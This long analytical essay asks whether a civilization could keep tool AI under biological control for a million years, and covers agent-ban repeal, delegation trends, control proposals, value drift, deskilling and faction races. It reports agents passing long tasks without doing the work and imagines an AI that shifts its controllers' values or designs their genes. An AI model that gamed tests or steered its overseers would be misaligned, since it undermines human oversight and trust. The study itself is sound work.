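Suppose the assembly reconsiders its ban on agents every ten years. In a million years it will vote 100,000 times. For the ban to have an even chance of surviving all those votes, the chance of repeal can average no more than about 7 in a million per vote. A chance of 1 in 10,000 would suggest overwhelming support for the ban, yet it gives a control half-life of only 69,000 years. These figures cover only open repeal, and not cases like the engineers in the valley, who never asked for a vote.

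The chance of repeal could fall over time. After 10,000 years, the ban might be so deeply rooted that hardly anyone thinks of lifting it, and the total risk could then stay small. But emergencies make repeal more likely. If the next comet is eighty hours away instead of eighty years, the assembly will have a strong reason to let the machine act without approval. It must later withdraw that permission, perhaps from the system that has just saved everyone.

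Several things could weaken or end this pressure. If technology reached its limits and most projects had to wait for ships or slow construction, a two-year debate before acting would matter little. The pressure would also be weaker if no rival could profit from adopting agents first. Or a civilization could make tools hard to turn into agents, for example by building machines that can only print their answers on paper. Agents would still have an advantage, but fewer people could create one, because doing so would require new hardware, which is easier to notice than a few lines of code.

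History offers some examples of restraint, but none seems to be a good precedent for giving up agents. A good precedent would be a technology that was cheap, easy to hide and very profitable, and that everyone still gave up for thousands of years. A commenter on Karnofsky's argument pointed out that nobody, as far as we know, has built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon that would spread extreme fallout. The bomb is a poor precedent because, as another commenter replied, a weapon able to destroy the planet benefits no one, whereas agents could be valuable to their owners.

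### What people delegated in 2025 and 2026

The clearest measurements are of how much agents can do alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the agent is expected to complete half the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), the model Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, which is about a sevenfold increase each year. In January, METR (2026) reported that even its updated test had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

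Agents are much less dependable than one might assume from the 50 percent figure. The best models Metavert describes have horizons of 16 hours or more at 50 percent reliability, but only three to four hours at 80 percent. Reviewers also judged that in at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, the agents had passed the test without properly doing the work.

Time horizons measure ability, but figures from AI companies suggest that people are also increasingly choosing not to approve every step. In September 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index reported that the share of conversations in which users handed Claude a whole task had risen from 27 to 39 percent in about eight months. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, 77 percent of uses were automation.

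The company also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). They used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier, but most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. The number of actions its programming agent took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to about 21 in six months.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2025 that well over 30 percent of the company's new code involved AI suggestions that programmers had accepted. The AI was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because a person decided whether to use each suggestion. A month later the company described AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs, tests them and improves the best ones by itself. One of its discoveries cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent, so an AI had led a small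 part of the research that improves AI.

People delegate to AI mostly for ordinary reasons. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes companies' work on agents to business sense and user demand. Anthropic's engineers said they delegated work that was dull, unimportant or easy to check. One compared the process to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes, then on partly familiar ones, and finally even on the daily commute. The comparison illustrates how people stop checking the advice of a tool like Google Maps, which Karnofsky had used as his model of a safe tool.

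This evidence counts against the idea that very capable AI will remain a tool by default. When few laws prevented it, people began turning tools into agents within a few years of being able to. The evidence is much less useful for estimating the risk per century in a civilization that has banned agents, because nobody has tried such a ban. The pressure might last forever, or it might fade once the technology matures. We would expect rapid delegation in the first decade either way, so seeing it doesn't help us tell which is true.

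No one can extend the trend very far either. If the length of tasks agents can complete started at 12 hours and doubled every 129 days, in less than six years they would be completing tasks that take a century of nonstop human work, and less than five years after that, tasks that take a million years. Lasting control depends on what happens after the brief transition these measurements describe.

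### Services, scientists and closed gates

Several researchers have proposed ways to get most of the benefits of powerful AI without general-purpose agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes AI as many services, each with a limited task. An airline might use one service to predict demand, another to draft schedules and a third to check that crews get enough rest, while its managers decide what to do. Other services would develop new ones on request. Together, all these services could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could, though none of them would have the goal of running the airline.

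Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) illustrated the idea with Google Translate and AlphaGo, two separate systems that nobody had any reason to combine. Since then, companies have found good reasons to build general models, and the same chatbot now translates, writes software and proves theorems. Drexler's proposal was also partly a recommendation, and a civilization could still follow it. The main objection is that services are easy to combine. Someone could turn the airline's services, each safe alone, into an agent by connecting them in a loop and telling them to maximise profit.

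Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, wants to remove goals from the AI itself. He and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would propose theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to calculate how probable an answer is. The system wouldn't imitate people or try to please them. If a politician calls a dam safe, it would record that the politician said so and estimate separately whether the dam is safe. In principle, more computing power would make the system more honest as well as more capable, because its answers would get closer to the correct probabilities.

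But Tallinn's master program could use an honest calculator of probabilities to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, and then take the best one. Bengio's design makes a tool less likely to develop goals of its own, but its owners can still give it goals.

Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents, to block any action that is too likely to cause harm. A civilization that did this would have accepted agents, and its safety would depend on the threshold for blocking. If its agents took a million actions a day, each with the highest permitted risk of causing a permanent loss of control, that risk would have to be about 2 in a quadrillion to give an even chance of keeping control for a million years. Nearly all actions would be far safer than the limit, so a looser one might be enough, but nobody could check by experience that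 the estimates were accurate for probabilities that small.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence and build tools instead. He worries about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one or two of these traits, such as a highly intelligent program that only predicts how proteins fold, could be legal. Governments would cap the computing power used to train or run any model, and developers of systems that combine all three traits would face strict legal liability.

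Unlike the other two proposals, a cap on computing power deals directly with people who want agents. It becomes less effective over time because better algorithms do more with the same computing power. If the cap allows a thousandth of what a dangerous system needs, and progress halves that requirement every ten years, the cap stops working after a century. If the requirement halves only once every thousand years, the cap lasts about 10,000 years. It could work permanently only if it were below the minimum computing power that any dangerous agent needs. That minimum is probably low, since the human brain is both general and autonomous and uses about 20 watts. A cap below it might also rule out most useful tools.

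### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who organises AI safety research, think that control would fail eventually even if nobody wanted agents to have more power. Ellen explained the argument to a wider audience in *The Control Problem* (2023). It concerns machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without people, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Such machinery has a huge number of parts, both hardware and software, which change as it learns, repairs itself and makes replacements.
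2. Some changes happen to make a part last longer or spread further. Those parts become more common, whether or not anyone intended it.
3. Machines and living things need different conditions. Chip factories use extreme heat and poisonous chemicals, while animals need water, oxygen and mild temperatures. Over time, selection therefore favours parts that make the world better for machines and worse for life.
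4. A control system would have to notice, predict and correct these effects. But the parts affect the world in more ways than any control system could follow, and the control system's own parts are changing too.
5. So control eventually fails, and the machinery makes the planet unliveable.

Landry and Ellen call this substrate-needs convergence, because the machinery converges on whatever its physical material, or substrate, needs. This convergence doesn't depend on the goals the designers gave the machines.

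Even very weak selection can matter over such long times. Suppose one component in a billion has a variation that makes it 1 percent more likely than the others to be used in the next generation of machines. If each generation lasts ten years, the variation will stay rare for thousands of years, but after about 21,000 years half of all components will have it. A century-long safety test would show almost no change in how common it is.

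But the second step requires parts to pass on their variations. If every new part comes from the same verified design, a variation disappears when its part wears out. The fourth step also overstates what control requires. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking individual air molecules, and a civilization could monitor the oxygen in its air and shut down factories when it falls. Bodies hold back selection among their own cells, which would otherwise lead to cancer, and bowhead whales do this for up to two centuries with far more cells than we have. Landry and Ellen could reply that every whale dies in the end, but a civilization can replace its machines. Their argument also gives no rate, so "eventually" could mean a thousand years or a trillion, and it doesn't show whether control would last for a million years.

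It also doesn't apply directly to tools that can't maintain themselves. If biological crews run the mines, power stations and chip factories, a part spreads only because someone orders more of it. When people stop ordering parts, the machines wear out. The selection is then more like plant breeding than evolution in the wild.

Breeders don't always get what they intend, though. Rye probably began as a weed in wheat fields. Farmers pulled up the plants that looked least like wheat, so the rye that survived came to resemble it. In the same way, reviewers who reject every design that looks dangerous may end up with designs that only look safe. Buyers who prefer tools that need less supervision will get tools that are more and more like agents. This weaker kind of selection could continue as long as people choose between designs.

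The full argument applies once machines run the whole supply chain. A civilization could prevent that by keeping biological workers in its factories, even when machines would do the work better. In every century, production would be slower and mistakes more common as a result, and someone would point out how much the civilization could save by replacing the workers with machines.

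## Changes in the values, skills and biology of the controllers

Biological beings can lose control of tool AI even if the tools never change. The species that found the comet could spend a million years running the same verified machine, which only answers questions. In that time, its users might stop wanting to make decisions, forget how to make them, or eventually evolve into beings that can't.

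### Forty thousand generations

A million years is about 40,000 human generations. Let f be the chance that a generation fails to pass on its commitment to staying in charge. If failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the commitment survives with probability (1 − f)^40,000. For that probability to be one half, f has to be about 1.7 in 100,000, which is the limit of 7 in 100,000 per century divided among four generations. Written history covers only about 200 generations, so even a perfect record since the invention of writing would show just that f was probably below 1.5 percent.

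Real societies do repair such failures. A careless generation can read its grandparents' books, or have a narrow escape that reminds it why they were careful. What matters is whether it relearns the commitment before someone gives control away for good. Let r be the chance that a careless generation relearns it, and q the chance that it gives up control permanently. The effective failure rate per generation is then

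f × q/(q + r)

If a commitment lapses once in 1,000 generations and every lapse is permanent, its chance of lasting a million years is about 4 in 10^18. If each generation without the commitment instead has a 50 percent chance of relearning it and a 1 percent chance of giving up control, only one lapse in 51 is permanent, and the chance rises to about 46 percent. The commitment can then lapse nearly 60 times as often as the no-repair limit allows and still have close to an even chance of lasting that long.

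Slow relearning helps much less. If r is 5 percent, relearning typically takes about 20 generations, and the chance of lasting a million years is about 0.1 percent. A civilization can also improve its chances by making it slow and difficult to give away control, since halving q helps about as much as doubling r.

### How long commitments have lasted

The record of states is discouraging. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman found that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average, and that their lifetimes fitted a constant risk of ending, which works out at 37 percent per century. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) studied hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. States did not become safer with age in either study. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national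 constitutions written since 1789 have lasted about 17 years on average.

Some religions have lasted longer, for about 3,000 years, but that is only 120 generations. Egyptians worshipped the goddess Isis for nearly that long, until the emperor Justinian closed her last great temple in the sixth century. Judaism has lasted for a similar time and still has millions of followers.

An institution can also survive while its rules change. In 1179 a Church council denied communion and Christian burial to notorious moneylenders. As trade grew, theologians accepted more and more exceptions, and by the 1830s Church officials in Rome were telling priests not to trouble people who lent at moderate interest. A ban on AI agents could also end through exceptions, first for agents that operate floodgates and then for agents in hospitals, without a vote on the ban itself.

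A commitment can outlast the state that made it. Some German courts applied Roman law until 1900, more than four centuries after the last Roman emperor died in Constantinople. Biological control doesn't require any particular government to survive, so an estimate based on how long states last would overstate the risk of losing control. The size of the error depends on how often new governments keep their predecessors' rules about AI.

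### Drift as the normal condition

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that it is normal for values to change, and that people should worry about it. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he says that by the time people are old, they have seen the new houses, roads and gadgets they expected, but they also find that even the world's deepest values seem to have changed. He finds this shocking because so much else in a civilization depends on those values.

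*Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson's explanation that cultures improve through natural selection among behaviours that people copy from one another. Selection needs enough variety and pressure to keep up with changes in the environment and with the culture's own random drift. Otherwise the culture drifts into behaviour that harms it. Hanson thinks that in today's rich and connected world, basic norms vary too little and bad ones rarely bring down the societies that hold them.

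A civilization with one rule about AI everywhere would have no neighbours with different rules to learn from. But more variety might not help, because a culture that let its AI act might outgrow the cautious ones, at least until something went wrong.

Small changes can add up over this many generations. If each generation's attitude differs from its parents' by a small random step, the typical distance from the starting point after n generations is the square root of n steps, or 200 steps after 40,000 generations. If each generation also corrects a tenth of its distance from a fixed standard, such as a founding text, the typical distance stays at about 2.3 steps while the correction continues. The standard has to be fixed because parents who correct their children towards their own views pass on all the drift they inherited. Even a founding text works only if people keep interpreting it the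 same way.

Other research suggests that drift might be slower than Hanson fears. The economist Nathan Nunn argues that relying on tradition can be an effective way to make decisions, and that it makes cultural traits change slowly, sometimes so slowly that they no longer suit the world around them. That is usually a disadvantage, but it would help a civilization that wanted a rule to last. Nunn and Paola Giuliano also found that tradition matters more to people whose ancestors lived in stable climates. Hanson is describing one of the fastest periods of change in history, and values might drift much less in a civilization whose technology had hardly changed for 100,000 years.

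### When a change of values is a loss of control

Biological control doesn't depend on what the controllers want. If the people on the comet-watchers' moon came to prefer dim light and the assembly put up a giant mirror to please them, the founders might be horrified, but biological beings would still be in control.

The founders might still want to prevent some changes. *A model of value drift*, which summarises a master's thesis in economics, points out that drift can mean growth in wisdom or the erosion of values people hold dear. But a generation whose values have eroded will probably think it has grown wiser.

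If people decide to hand power to AI and nobody can undo the decision, it is their last exercise of control. John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that the principle of freedom can't require that someone be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up all future use of his freedom. The case against a permanent handover is stronger, because the generation that decides also binds all later ones. A trial that later generations could cancel would leave them in control, as long as they still knew how to cancel it.

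It isn't obvious that a civilization should prevent every permanent handover of control. The assembly might come to believe that its machine can suffer and that owning it is wrong. An unbreakable rule against freeing the machine would prevent a disastrous mistake if this belief were false, but would make the civilization continue a serious wrong for hundreds of thousands of years if it were true. Any rule that nobody can change carries this risk, because it protects bad values as well as good ones. Freeing the machine would still end biological control, even if the belief were true.

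The machine could also shift its controllers' values further than random drift would. People who ask a machine about orbits will probably also ask it about ethics, and its answers might lean very slightly in one direction. Pushes in the same direction add up, while random steps partly cancel out. If the machine pushed each generation's attitudes by only a hundredth of a random step, it would move them 400 steps in a million years, twice the typical distance from random drift alone. Members of the assembly would still cast every vote, but the machine would largely have determined what they wanted, even though nobody planned it.

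### What nuclear regulators were willing to assume

Some nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so US regulators have had to decide how long a safety plan can rely on institutions. The *Assurance requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations call for active institutional controls, such as guards and maintenance, to continue at disposal sites for as long as practicable. But an assessment of whether the waste will stay isolated may not count on these controls for more than 100 years after disposal. The *Institutional requirements* in the same code, which cover other disposal sites, limit reliance on institutional controls to 100 years after the site's owner takes control.

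The rule is a cautious planning assumption, not a prediction that the guards will leave in year 101. It requires a site to be safe even if nobody is looking after it. A civilization with powerful AI might be unable to meet that standard, because a tool stays a tool only if people keep refusing to let it act.

Government scientists also asked experts what might happen after the guards had left the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), an underground repository in New Mexico for waste from nuclear weapons work. In *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991), 16 experts from fields such as law, physics and political science estimated how likely people were to disturb the waste by accident within 10,000 years. Working in four teams, they visited the site, spent about two months describing possible future societies,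 and then gave their probabilities in interviews with specialists.

The Boston team mainly estimated how often people would drill, dig or build near the waste. The other three gave direct estimates of how long control would last:

| Experts | Control of the site | Accidental intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest team | 0.1% chance that the US keeps political control for 10,000 years | about 8% in 10,000 years |
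| Washington A, three members | if present trends continue, the chance of active controls halves every 25 years | 23% in the first 200 years, 17% later |
| Washington A, fourth member | if present trends continue, 90% chance of active controls after 200 years, falling to zero by 2,000 | 7%, or 70% without active controls |
| Washington B team | 80% chance of prudent and effective government control in the first 200 years, 33% later | separate estimates for each activity |

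The Southwest team's estimate for US control corresponds to a half-life of about 1,000 years, or a risk of 6.7 percent per century. That is nearly 1,000 times the highest risk that would allow an even chance of lasting a million years. Washington B was much more hopeful, partly because it asked about prudent and effective government, which doesn't require the United States to survive and can return after a bad period. For AI, too, competent supervision by somebody matters more than the survival of any one state.

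The fourth member of Washington A thought that active controls could last, but with substantial harm to people, possibly including restrictions on human rights. He estimated that intrusion would be ten times as likely without those controls.

Most of the danger in the Southwest team's estimate comes from a "seesaw" future, in which technology declines and later recovers, so that people can drill again but have forgotten the buried waste. A civilization that kept powerful AI might face a similar danger after a dark age, if people relearned how to build the machines before they understood why their ancestors never let them act.

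Partial memory of a buried hazard can be worse than none. Hora and colleagues note that people who know something is buried, but not what it is, may dig it up out of curiosity. Two teams suggested considering no markers at all. A later panel disagreed, and *Expert judgment on markers to deter inadvertent human intrusion* lists the panel's principles for markers, such as truthful messages in several forms and materials not worth stealing. A sealed room containing a machine that could answer any question would attract more visitors than contaminated waste buried in a salt bed.

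These numbers are informed guesses that nobody can check, and Hora and colleagues call predicting the future folly. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. A civilization that consults its machines every day is unlikely to forget they exist, but it has much stronger reasons to misuse them than anyone has to drill into nuclear waste.

### Skills that nobody needs

A civilization may lose the ability to control its AI while still wanting to. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found early signs of lost skill among experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before they began using AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may explain part of the fall. If AI caused it, the doctors began to lose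 a skill within months.

People can also bring a skill back. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to make it unnecessary, and resumed teaching it in 2015 because of worries about attacks on satellite navigation. Textbooks and officers who knew the method were still available, but they might not be after a gap of 3,000 years.

Lo and Zhao give a reason why skills could disappear even when everyone knows that AI sometimes fails. Most of their paper concerns AI systems that multiply as people deploy them. A family of systems can use resources to help people or put everything into its own growth. A family that helps can do better in the long run if some failures hit the whole family at once and people restore the helpful systems first. This requires that people can tell which systems are helpful and that the systems still need people to restore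 them.

An appendix applies the same mathematics to people. In each generation, everyone either keeps the ability to manage without AI or relies on it. Independence is costly in normal times and reduces a person's number of offspring by a fraction c. With probability p per human generation, the AI fails and only independent people have offspring. If a share f of a human lineage stays independent, its average growth rate, in logarithms, is

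p log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

The first term covers generations in which the AI fails, and the second covers normal ones. A lineage without any independent members dies out at the first failure, while one in which everybody is independent pays the full cost every time. Setting the derivative to zero gives the share that natural selection favours:

f = p/c

If independence carries a 30 percent penalty (c) and the AI fails in one generation out of ten (p), a third of people stay independent. If p is larger than c, everyone does.

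That may not be enough for control. Lo and Zhao assume that the penalties people can impose on badly behaved AI are proportional to the share of people who could manage without it. In one example, independence lowers reproductive success by 30 percent, and control requires 40 percent of people to be independent. Selection preserves that many only if the AI fails in at least 12 percent of human generations, or about once in 200 years. If it failed once in 10,000 years, fewer than 1 percent would stay independent. Making AI more reliable would therefore reduce the risk of accidents but also weaken a civilization's ability to manage without it.

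The willingness to check what AI does could disappear for a similar reason. Checking takes effort, but everyone benefits from it. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who check become a smaller share of the population unless they keep enough of the benefit. If checking slowed the checkers' population growth by 1 percent per generation and everyone benefited equally, they would fall from 99 percent of the population to less than half a percent in about 25,000 years. If checkers keep enough of the benefit, checking can spread, but only once enough people do it.

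The model assumes that children inherit skills genetically and that everyone who relies on AI goes childless when it fails. Real societies can teach skills in schools and pay specialists out of taxes, so a few thousand well-trained inspectors might be enough. But they would need realistic practice, which is scarce when the machines almost never fail. Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and suggest that institutions may have to preserve more independence than individuals would choose.

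### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if no AI tries to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue, rulers have less reason to care what citizens want, much as a government funded by oil can ignore its taxpayers. Economic power can then influence laws and culture, which makes the loss harder to reverse.

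Faithful tools could help people keep their influence in a society where ownership and votes are widely spread and people act on the tools' warnings. The tools could warn citizens that their influence was shrinking and suggest new laws while citizens still had the power to pass them. People who own the machines could also live on the income without working. The tools would be less help to people who have already lost their bargaining power, because knowing how to regain influence doesn't give them the means to do it.

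Biological control could survive even if Kulveit and colleagues are right about most citizens. If a few hundred people owned all the machines and could overrule them at will, biological beings would still be in control, though nearly everyone else would have lost their say. That control would end only if those few also stopped making the decisions. A small ruling group may be especially likely to stop, since it has fewer people to learn difficult skills and more work to delegate.

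### Could intelligence evolve away?

Biology also matters over a million years. Mammal species typically last about one or two million years in the fossil record. If the average is one million and the risk of disappearing is constant, a species has a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years, which would already put its chance of keeping control below even. But some species disappear from the record by evolving into others, and their descendants count as biological controllers. Control then depends on whether those descendants can still understand and direct their machines.

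Evolution could change the controllers' traits much faster than it replaces a species. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) studied about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 and found that gene variants associated with longer schooling were becoming less common. A combined score for them fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. At that pace it would fall by ten standard deviations in 10,000 years. The trend probably won't last that long, and Icelanders were getting more education over the same period. Still, selection too weak for anyone to notice could have large effects over a million years.

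Karl Schroeder's science fiction novel *Permanence* (2002) takes this idea to its conclusion. Ćirković, in an essay also called *Permanence*, examines it as a possible explanation for why astronomers haven't found older civilizations. The argument goes like this:

1. Intelligence is a biological trait like any other, so natural selection preserves it only while it helps its owners reproduce.
2. Species use conscious thought mainly for problems they haven't mastered. Once they have mastered one, instinct can take over, as it does when people throw a stone without calculating its path.
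3. Technology needs a functioning society to maintain it, and over millions of years wars, revolts and breakdowns will interrupt it. A human colony in a swamp may do well for centuries, but crocodiles only have to swim and eat.
4. So descendants who fit their surroundings without tools eventually replace the toolmakers.

In the novel, the builders of an ancient civilization called Dis know about this danger and try to prevent it, but fitter descendants who have no tools still replace them on all their worlds.

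Powerful tool AI could make the second step happen sooner, because people could stop thinking about a problem without mastering it first, by asking the AI instead. But natural selection doesn't remove a trait just because it has become unnecessary. Intelligence would decline if it was a reproductive disadvantage, for example because large brains use a lot of energy, or if harmful mutations accumulated. It might persist for other reasons, such as helping people win arguments and find partners.

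Ćirković has a different objection. A civilization could build "concentric rings" of safety mechanisms, each starting when the ones inside it have failed. Any one ring will fail sooner or later, but he sees no clear reason why the whole system couldn't last if people kept rebuilding it. Five independent rings, each with a 10 percent chance of failing in a given century, would all fail in the same century only once in 100,000 centuries on average, which would give a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years. But a slow decline in intelligence would affect the people who maintain every ring.

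If Schroeder were right, old worlds would have neither biological controllers nor ruling machines. Tools that only answer questions would go unused once nobody could ask any. Natural selection may end biological control in this way without producing the universe of machines that Dick expects.

### Editing genes and living longer

Genetic engineering could slow such changes. A human child has roughly 60 or 70 new mutations, so a single line of descent would pick up more than two million in 40,000 generations. A civilization could store reference genomes, compare each generation with them and correct harmful changes before birth. It could also choose genes that support intelligence, even if natural selection worked against them.

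The same technology would allow much faster change in the wrong direction. Evolution might take thousands of generations to make people more trusting of authority, but parents with access to gene editing could do it in one. They would probably also ask the AI which edits to make. An AI that designed its own controllers could influence every later decision they made, even if it never acted without permission. A civilization could reduce this danger by having people check every design and changing as few genes as possible.

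Longer lives would mean fewer generations. If each generation lasted 1,000 years, there would be 1,000 in a million years. Without repair, the limit on the failure rate per generation would then be about 7 in 10,000, which is 40 times the earlier limit. People who remembered why their civilization had banned agents could also explain the reasons to the young for centuries.

But someone who lives for 1,000 years has more time to change their mind. If individuals' values drifted as much per century as values now drift between generations, longer lives would bring no benefit. Longer lives could also make mistakes harder to correct, because leaders who had stopped checking the machine's advice might stay in power for centuries.

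## Defection by one faction among many

Even if nearly everyone in a civilization wants to keep control of AI and knows how, one faction can lose that control for everyone. A faction is any group that can build or alter AI without the consent of the rest, such as a government, a company, a sect, or even one person with a workshop if the technology becomes cheap enough.

### The weakest-link formula

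Suppose there are N factions, and each has a chance q per century of releasing an autonomous AI. If they decide independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one releases an AI is

1 − (1 − q)^N

This is the formula for compounding over time, with factions in place of centuries. A thousand factions run the same risk in one century as a single faction in a thousand centuries. If q is 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one release per century among a thousand factions is 63 percent.

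The others might still stop the AI. Let c be the chance that they fail to contain it, which means shutting it down or confining it before it becomes too powerful to stop. Each faction then has a chance qc of causing a permanent loss of control, and the risk for the whole civilization is 1 − (1 − qc)^N. When this is small, it is roughly

Nqc

Nq is the average number of releases per century. To have a 50% chance of keeping control for a million years, the civilization has to keep Nqc below about 7 in 100,000, even if nothing else can go wrong. The table shows what that requires with 1,000 factions.

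| Chance of release per faction per century | Average releases per century | Containment may fail at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | once in 144,000 releases |
| 0.1% | 1 | once in 14,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | once in 144 |
| One in a million | 0.001 | once in 14 |

If each faction had a 0.1 percent chance of a release per century, the civilization would face about 10,000 releases in a million years and would have to contain every one. If it couldn't contain any, that chance would have to stay below 7 in 100 million. Making releases ten times rarer helps as much as making containment fail a tenth as often, but a civilization whose factions rarely defect gets little practice at containment.

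Real factions vary in recklessness, and the most reckless ones add the most to the total risk. If 999 factions each have a one in a million chance of a release and the last has a 1 percent chance, that one faction accounts for 91 percent of the total.

The factions may not decide independently. If all 1,000 always made the same choice, the chance of any release would fall from 63 percent to 0.1 percent per century. But if one faction released an AI, all of them would, leaving no faction to contain the AIs. The 0.1 percent chance is also still 14 times the million-year limit.

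Containment depends heavily on how quickly the other factions find a released AI. Suppose the AI starts with a millionth of the civilization's computing power and doubles its share every week. It would have about 1/4,000 of the total after eight weeks and about a quarter after 18.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to be among the best defences against AI that someone has built carelessly or uses maliciously. Tool-keepers could ask their machines to find the escaped system and suggest ways to stop it. But people would have to approve each move while it acted without waiting, so they would be strongly tempted to release an agent of their own.

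### Racing for gain, and out of fear

A faction might break a ban on agents because an agent would make it rich or because it fears a rival will build one first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both motives in a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a skill drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

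Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, they take full precautions. The next table shows the chance of disaster under the model's formulas when μ is 1. At that value, dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in skill.

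| What teams know | Enmity 1, two teams | Enmity 1, five teams | Enmity 0.5, two teams | Enmity 0.5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Disaster is usually more likely when more teams compete. Reducing the enmity between them always lowers the risk. It is dangerous for teams to know how they compare, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

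Contrary to the general rule, adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster if teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

Tool-keepers need to know what every faction is building in order to contain a release, but in the model the same knowledge can make a race more dangerous. However, the model leaves out the main reason for inspections, because nobody in it can use information to stop a reckless team. Reducing enmity is more useful advice, though very demanding. With 1,000 teams, no knowledge of skill and μ at 1, teams take full precautions only if enmity is no higher than 0.001. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest merging teams and favouring kinds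 of technology in which recklessness brings little advantage.

Fear can also start a race between factions that both want to protect everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this "benevolent preemption". Suppose the people on two of the comet-watchers' moons each believe that those on the other are building an agent and will be careless with it. Each group concludes that the species would be safer if its own careful engineers finished first. Both groups could be sincere, but by racing they would give up much of the care that they expected to make their own agent safer.

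### Honest disagreement and sympathy

A faction may break a ban even if it has no rival and no selfish motive. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all care only about the common good. Each member can take some action alone, and each estimates the action's value with a random error. The action happens if any one of them judges it to be good, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

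Suppose releasing an agent would be harmful, with a value of −1, and the errors in the factions' estimates of that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each faction then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the release would be good. By the weakest-link formula, the chance that at least one of four factions makes this mistake is about 50 percent.

With 1,000 factions, a release is practically certain. The release would have to be 3.2 times as harmful for the chance to fall to one half. Real errors may be worse than under a bell curve, since a large population usually includes a few groups with very strange beliefs.

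Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

To avoid the curse, a faction can ask what it would believe if everyone else had considered acting and decided against it. In one of the paper's examples, two agents should each act only if their estimate of the action's value is above 0.54, and four agents only if it is above 1. Factions can also vote and accept the result while continuing to disagree, a policy the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought." In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar,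 California, the following February.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the unilateralist's curse applies to all agents, because sufficiently rational agents correct for it even without communicating. But to rely on this, a civilization with 1,000 factions would need every faction to be that rational in every century.

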